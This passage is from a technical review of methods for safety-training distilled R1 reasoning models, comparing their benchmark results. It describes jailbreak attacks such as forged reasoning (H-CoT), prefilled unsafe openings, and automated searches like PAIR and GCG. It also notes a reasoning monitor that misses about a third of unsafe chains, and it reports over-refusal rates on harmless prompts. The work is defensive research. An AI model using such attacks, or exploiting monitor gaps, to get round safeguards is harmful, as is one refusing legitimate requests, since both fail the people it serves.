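Reinforcement learning can give a model the same practice without rewarding bad reasoning. The trainer writes the bad reasoning, the model continues from it, and the reward depends on the model's final response. RECAP, the method in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Smith and colleagues, 2025), works this way.

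For a harmful prompt, the planted reasoning comes from a model with weak safety training or none, so it heads towards compliance. For a harmless prompt, the planted reasoning is overly cautious. In both cases, the model being trained earns a high reward only if it overrides the planted text and gives an appropriate answer. Peng and colleagues plant text only during training, so the model writes all its own reasoning once it is in use.

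Planted reasoning also solves a problem that arises when a model is already fairly safe. Like the training behind R1 itself, these methods have the model answer each prompt several times and compare the attempts with one another. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, the weight it gets in the update is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The model learns by comparing attempts at the same prompt, so it learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. Suppose it responds safely to a harmful request 98% of the time. About 72% of groups of 16 independent attempts will then be entirely safe (0.98¹⁶), and the model will learn nothing from them. If a flawed opening lowers the chance of a safe response to 60%, almost every group will contain both safe and unsafe attempts.

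Liu and colleagues found that after about 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the average reward was close to its maximum and the training signal had dropped sharply. They dealt with this in advance by discarding prompts on which the model always succeeded or always failed.

The RECAP figures below come from a competing paper, *Self-ReSET*, which tested RECAP alongside its own method. RECAP's code was not public at the time, so *Self-ReSET* used its own implementation. Training used 3,000 prompts, with planted text, apparently 500 tokens long, in half of the data. The unsafe text came from the unrepaired 7B model, and the overly cautious text came from the same model after it was fine-tuned on STAR-1's harmful examples until it refused too much.

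### Self-ReSET: practice on the model's own mistakes

Text planted from outside may not resemble the model's own errors, which change during training. Self-ReSET therefore collects the planted text from the model as it trains. A second model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, reads the reasoning and labels each token by whether the text so far is unsafe. If it flags two tokens in a row, the program cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and stores the request and the unsafe opening in a buffer.

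The model then has to continue from these stored openings. It receives a reward of 1 if it responds safely to a harmful request or answers a harmless request safely without refusing, and 0 otherwise. The buffer holds 256 openings and drops the oldest when full, which keeps them close to the model's current behaviour. The program does not store new openings from attempts that began from a stored one, so errors can't compound.

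The group took 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless training prompts from STAR-1 and WildJailbreak. All were direct requests, so the jailbreak prompts in the tests differ from them in style. The table gives safety rates in percent, averaged over four responses to each prompt. Fortress is a set of expert-written adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. "Plain reinforcement learning" uses the same prompts and rewards without planted text. The last column shows the share of XSTest questions that the model answered.

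| Model | Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Fortress | H-CoT | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | none | 23.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 0 | 91.2 |
| | STAR-1 | 92.4 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 1.0 | 73.6 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 86.1 | 70.5 | 66.4 | 3.0 | 95.2 |
| | RECAP | 86.9 | 74.9 | 69.5 | 2.0 | 94.0 |
| | Self-ReSET | 85.1 | 91.3 | 82.4 | 23.5 | 96.4 |
| Llama 8B | none | 30.1 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 0 | 96.4 |
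| | STAR-1 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 72.6 | 0.5 | 85.2 |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 97.3 | 87.8 | 74.2 | 1.0 | 91.2 |
| | RECAP | 97.8 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 10.5 | 94.4 |
| | Self-ReSET | 98.4 | 94.6 | 87.7 | 37.0 | 98.4 |

On HarmBench, which uses direct requests, STAR-1 scores highest of the 7B models and Self-ReSET scores lowest of the four trained ones. On WildJailbreak, Self-ReSET leads STAR-1 by 16 points, an advantage that a test using only direct requests would have missed. Self-ReSET also answered more harmless questions than the unrepaired models and scored slightly higher on the 2024 AIME.

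The evidence that a model learns more from its own mistakes is mixed. On WildJailbreak, Self-ReSET beat RECAP by 16 points with the 7B model but by less than two with the 8B. RECAP improved on plain reinforcement learning by only about five points at either size. The 7B comparison should have favoured RECAP, since its unsafe text came from the same model before training. But when started from 500 tokens of unsafe reasoning, the length used in its training, the RECAP-trained 7B model gave a safe answer only 19.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the Self-ReSET version.

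The H-CoT column adds evidence on forged reasoning, using prompts that Kuo and colleagues prepared for DeepSeek-R1 with altered reasoning placed in the user's message. The STAR-1 models refuse more than nine in ten direct requests, but they gave unsafe responses to these prompts 99.0% and 99.5% of the time. Self-ReSET did considerably better but still gave unsafe responses 76.5% and 63.0% of the time.

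The method also depends on the model that monitors the reasoning. The group tested this monitor on 2,935 partial chains of thought, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. When it flagged a chain as unsafe, it was right 94.2% of the time, but the published error counts imply that it missed about a third of the unsafe chains. The training therefore includes little practice on the kinds of unsafe reasoning that the monitor cannot recognise. *Self-ReSET* acknowledges that monitors fitted to the model's own errors might do better.

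A typical training run takes about 150 GPU-hours on a model of this size. STAR-1's takes six, though possibly on different hardware.

### DeShortcut-Align: less weight on markers and alarming words

DeShortcut-Align separately targets the two behaviors that Liu and colleagues identified in repaired models: refusing because the usual template surrounds a request, and refusing because the request contains certain words.

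To find the words, the group replaces the tokens of a harmful request one at a time with a neutral placeholder and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes. For a token w, the score is

S(w) = | average over the refusal's tokens yₜ of [log p(yₜ | x with w replaced, r) − log p(yₜ | x, r)] |,

where r is the model's reasoning, which stays the same in both cases. The group averages the score over three versions of the prompt with more or less of the template. It then gives GPT-4o the highest-scoring words, at most 15 per request, and has it write a harmless question that uses them. DeepSeek-R1 supplies the answers. This produced 627 harmless examples to go with STAR-1's 1,000 harmful requests.

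The consistency loss addresses the template. For each harmful example the model makes two predictions of the same safe response y. In one it sees the whole input X. In the other, X′, a mask prevents it from attending to the template's markers, so it has to produce the response from the request alone. The training loss is

L = −log p(y | X) − α · log p(y | X′), with α = 0.5.

The second term starts in the third of five epochs. For reinforcement learning, the group adds a similar term, but only for attempts that GPT-4o scored as clearly safe, so that training does not push the model to repeat an unsafe response.

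The template gap is the safety rate with the template minus the rate without it, averaged over StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak and WildChat. On the 7B model, the full method reduced it from 12.83 to 3.57 points with supervised fine-tuning and from 6.54 to 3.63 with reinforcement learning. The gap was 15.40 points for STAR-1 and 8.99 for RealSafe-R1.

A gap can also shrink because the higher of the two scores falls. The group tested each half of the method alone, and its results make it possible to see which score moved. These are the figures for the 7B model with supervised fine-tuning, in percent, with the third column calculated from the published scores:

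| Training | Safe with template | Safe without template | Gap | Harmless prompts not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.2 | 77.4 | 12.8 | 48.7 |
| With the consistency loss only | 91.1 | 86.2 | 4.8 | 48.0 |
| With the harmless questions only | 85.9 | 71.5 | 14.4 | 28.0 |
| With both | 86.1 | 82.5 | 3.6 | 33.7 |

The consistency loss worked as intended, raising the score without the template by almost nine points and leaving over-refusal about the same. However, the model's average on four tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge fell from 62.1 to 60.7. The harmless questions reduced over-refusal but made the model less safe both with and without the template. With both parts in place, about 44% of the narrowing of the gap came from a lower score on normal prompts.

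In other cases, the gap between the safety rates with and without the template narrowed even though neither rate improved. With reinforcement learning on the 7B model, the rate without the template was 93.4% both before and after the method, and the gap narrowed only because the rate with the template fell from 99.9% to 97.1%. With supervised fine-tuning on the 14B model, the gap narrowed from 7.6 to 4.0 points, but the rate without the template fell from 87.8% to 84.7%.

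The clearer benefit of the reinforcement-learning version is that it refuses harmless prompts less often. It left 31.0% of them without a full answer, compared with 74.3% after the same training without the method. It averaged 65.8 on the same four ability tests, about two points below the unrepaired model's 67.7 and two above the score without the method. The supervised version averaged 62.8, slightly below STAR-1's 63.5.

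This is the only one of these methods whose creators ran automated searches against the finished R1 model. The supervised version responded safely to 86% of requests under PAIR, 95% under GCG and 94% under TAP. The reinforcement-learning version did so for 100%, 95% and 98%, respectively. The limits of those searches apply here too, including the final-answer feedback and the unstated budgets.

### SafeKey: using the model's own reading of the request

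SafeKey targets models that recognize a request as harmful but still comply. Zhou and colleagues observed that distilled R1 models begin by restating the request, and that the next sentence usually shows whether the response will be safe. They call it the key sentence.

To test whether the restatement contains enough information to recognize a harmful request, they collected 148 restatements from cases where a jailbreak had succeeded against their STAR-1 8B model. They showed each one to the same model without the original prompt and asked whether the request was safe. The model answered correctly for 80.4% of them, though it had complied with all of the original requests.

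All 148 test requests were harmful, so a model that calls everything unsafe would score 100%. Some of the repaired model's 80.4% may therefore come from a tendency to call requests unsafe, rather than from correctly identifying harmful ones. GPT-4o, which probably has less of this tendency, scored 59.9%.

SafeKey adds two objectives to fine-tuning on STAR-1's data. One attaches two small classifiers to the model. The first reads the model's internal activity over the request and the restatement together, and the second reads only the restatement. Each outputs a probability Sᵢ that the request belongs to class y = 1 in a safe-or-unsafe labelling, and the loss is

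L_head = −½ Σᵢ [y log Sᵢ + (1 − y) log(1 − Sᵢ)].

The gradient passes through the classifiers into the model, so training makes the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests easier to tell apart. The group discards the classifiers afterward.

The other objective hides the request and has the model predict the key sentence k from the restatement u alone:

L_mask = −Σ log p(kₜ | u, k₁ … kₜ₋₁).

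The group gives both terms a weight of 0.2 and adds them after 60% of training, because adding them earlier interfered with ordinary learning.

The SafeKey group also ran a prefilling test on 121 cases, starting each response with the first 20 tokens of a harmful response from the unrepaired 8B model. The 7B model gave harmful responses in 66.1% of cases before repair, 29.8% after training on STAR-1's data and 16.5% with SafeKey. The figures were 70.2%, 24.0% and 12.4% for the 8B model, and 48.8%, 18.2% and 7.4% for the 14B model. SafeKey achieved this without training on prefilled openings. However, 20 tokens is a short opening, and *Self-ReSET* found that models have more trouble recovering from longer unsafe passages.

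Almost all the improvement on the smaller models comes from the classifiers. Averaged over the six safety tests, the 7B model's rate of harmful responses fell from 25.6% to 18.5% with the classifiers alone, to 24.8% with the masking alone and to 17.8% with both. SafeKey makes over-refusal worse than STAR-1's data does, by about four to seven points on XSTest, and changes average scores on general tests by at most two points.

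Yang and colleagues trained an artificial token that acts even earlier, before the reasoning begins, but it changed little in models that had already gone through STAR-1 training.

### Which attacks each method has faced

Some of the published tests are much more demanding than others. The table covers tests on distilled R1 models, whoever ran them, but the RECAP row covers only the version re-created for *Self-ReSET*. "Search" here means running GCG, PAIR or TAP on the finished model.

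| Method | Training data | R1 models tested | Attacks unlike the training data | Search against the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvChain | 1,000 examples | 1.5B, 7B | Known jailbreak methods | No |
| RECAP, as re-created | 3,000 prompts | 7B, 8B | Jailbreak prompts, Fortress, H-CoT | No |
| Self-ReSET | 3,000 prompts | 7B, 8B | Jailbreak prompts, Fortress, H-CoT | No |
| DeShortcut-Align | 1,627 examples, or 510 to 620 prompts with reinforcement learning | 7B, 14B | Removed template, rewritten prompts | Yes, on the 7B |
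| SafeKey | 1,915 examples | 7B, 8B, 14B | Multi-turn conversations, planted openings | No |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 examples | 1.5B, 7B and others | HauntAttack, forged openings | Yes, on the 7B |

*Self-ReSET* describes RECAP as robust under adaptive attacks, but its own tests of RECAP use fixed prompts and fixed openings. Searching for new attacks matters most when testing methods that rehearse recovery, because an attacker who knows that a model has practised recovering from one kind of wrong turn can look for a different kind. With access to the weights, the attacker could automate that search. None of the tests in the table included one.

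No group compared all these methods under the same conditions. The Self-ReSET group tested its method alongside RECAP but not AdvChain. Liu and colleagues compared DeShortcut-Align with STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 but not with any of the recovery methods, and the SafeKey group compared its method only with plain fine-tuning. Ranking the methods by their published scores would be unreliable, since different groups got very different scores using the same STAR-1 data.

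### Whether a thousand examples are enough

RealSafe-R1 used 15,000 examples, and *AdvChain* claims to match it with 1,000. These are the attack success rates behind the claim, in percent, with refusals of harmless prompts in the last row:

| Test | STAR-1 (1,000) | AdvChain (1,000) | RealSafe-R1 (15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, known jailbreak methods | 28.1 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| 7B, WildJailbreak jailbreaks | 17.3 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
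| 1.5B, known jailbreak methods | 43.5 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| 1.5B, WildJailbreak jailbreaks | 27.3 | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| 7B, harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | 33.3 | 12.7 | 60.6 |

The claim holds on the first row. Most scores on that test are consistent with a set of 86 prompts, which would put AdvChain and RealSafe-R1 one response apart. On the WildJailbreak prompts, RealSafe-R1's rate is about half of AdvChain's, and at 1.5B it does better than AdvChain on every jailbreak and direct-request test the group ran. The models may not all have been tested on the same WildJailbreak prompts, since the jailbreak scores of STAR-1, SafeChain and UnsafeChain are consistent with a set of 150 prompts and RealSafe-R1's are not.

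The argument for a small dataset depends on the last row. By keyword count, the AdvChain 7B model refused 80.4% of WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreaks and 12.7% of its harmless prompts, a difference of 68 points. RealSafe-R1 refused 94.8% and 60.6%, respectively, a difference of 34 points. AdvChain seems much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If RealSafe-R1's lower attack success rate is mostly over-refusal, its 14,000 additional training examples made it more cautious but did little to improve this ability.

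A small dataset may also be enough for much of the safety training, because a model with billions of weights has already learned from ordinary text what a crime is and what a refusal looks like. The repair mostly has to connect the two. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training on 40,000 SafeChain examples instead of 1,000 gained only 3.5 points.

DeShortcut-Align's reinforcement-learning version, which trained the 7B model on 400 harmful and 220 harmless prompts, supports the same view. Under PAIR, the model resisted all 100 requests, compared with 94 for RealSafe-R1, and its failure rate on harmless prompts was less than half of RealSafe-R1's 69.0%. But using few prompts doesn't mean the method needs few examples, because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own. With four attempts per prompt over two epochs, the model learned from about 5,000 of its own responses.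 Self-ReSET's 3,000 prompts, at 16 attempts each over three epochs, come to about 144,000 responses.

The argument against small datasets is that a thousand fixed examples can show a model only a few of the ways reasoning goes wrong. Training on STAR-1 gave models no measurable protection against multi-turn jailbreaks, and SafeKey's additional objectives helped only modestly. STAR-1 also left the models almost defenceless against H-CoT. The reasoning errors in AdvChain's training data all come from one teacher model, and its creators acknowledge that these errors may not cover every safety violation and that the method handles only single-turn reasoning.

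More examples of the same kind would not necessarily fix this. RealSafe-R1 does better than STAR-1 against forged openings and HauntAttack-style disguises, but its training set of 15,000 examples is both larger than STAR-1's and different in content. A third of the examples are jailbreak prompts, and none are harmless. Existing comparisons therefore cannot separate the effect of more examples from that of their content, or from the over-refusal that came with them.

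A simple experiment would separate them. A group could build AdvChain-style examples from 1,000, 4,000 and 15,000 requests, keep the share of harmless ones constant, and train the same 7B model on each set with the same number of weight updates. It would then test all three models with PAIR, H-CoT and multi-turn attacks, along with harmless versions of each attack. If attack success rates kept falling as the set grew while refusals of harmless prompts stayed level, the larger datasets would be worth the extra effort.
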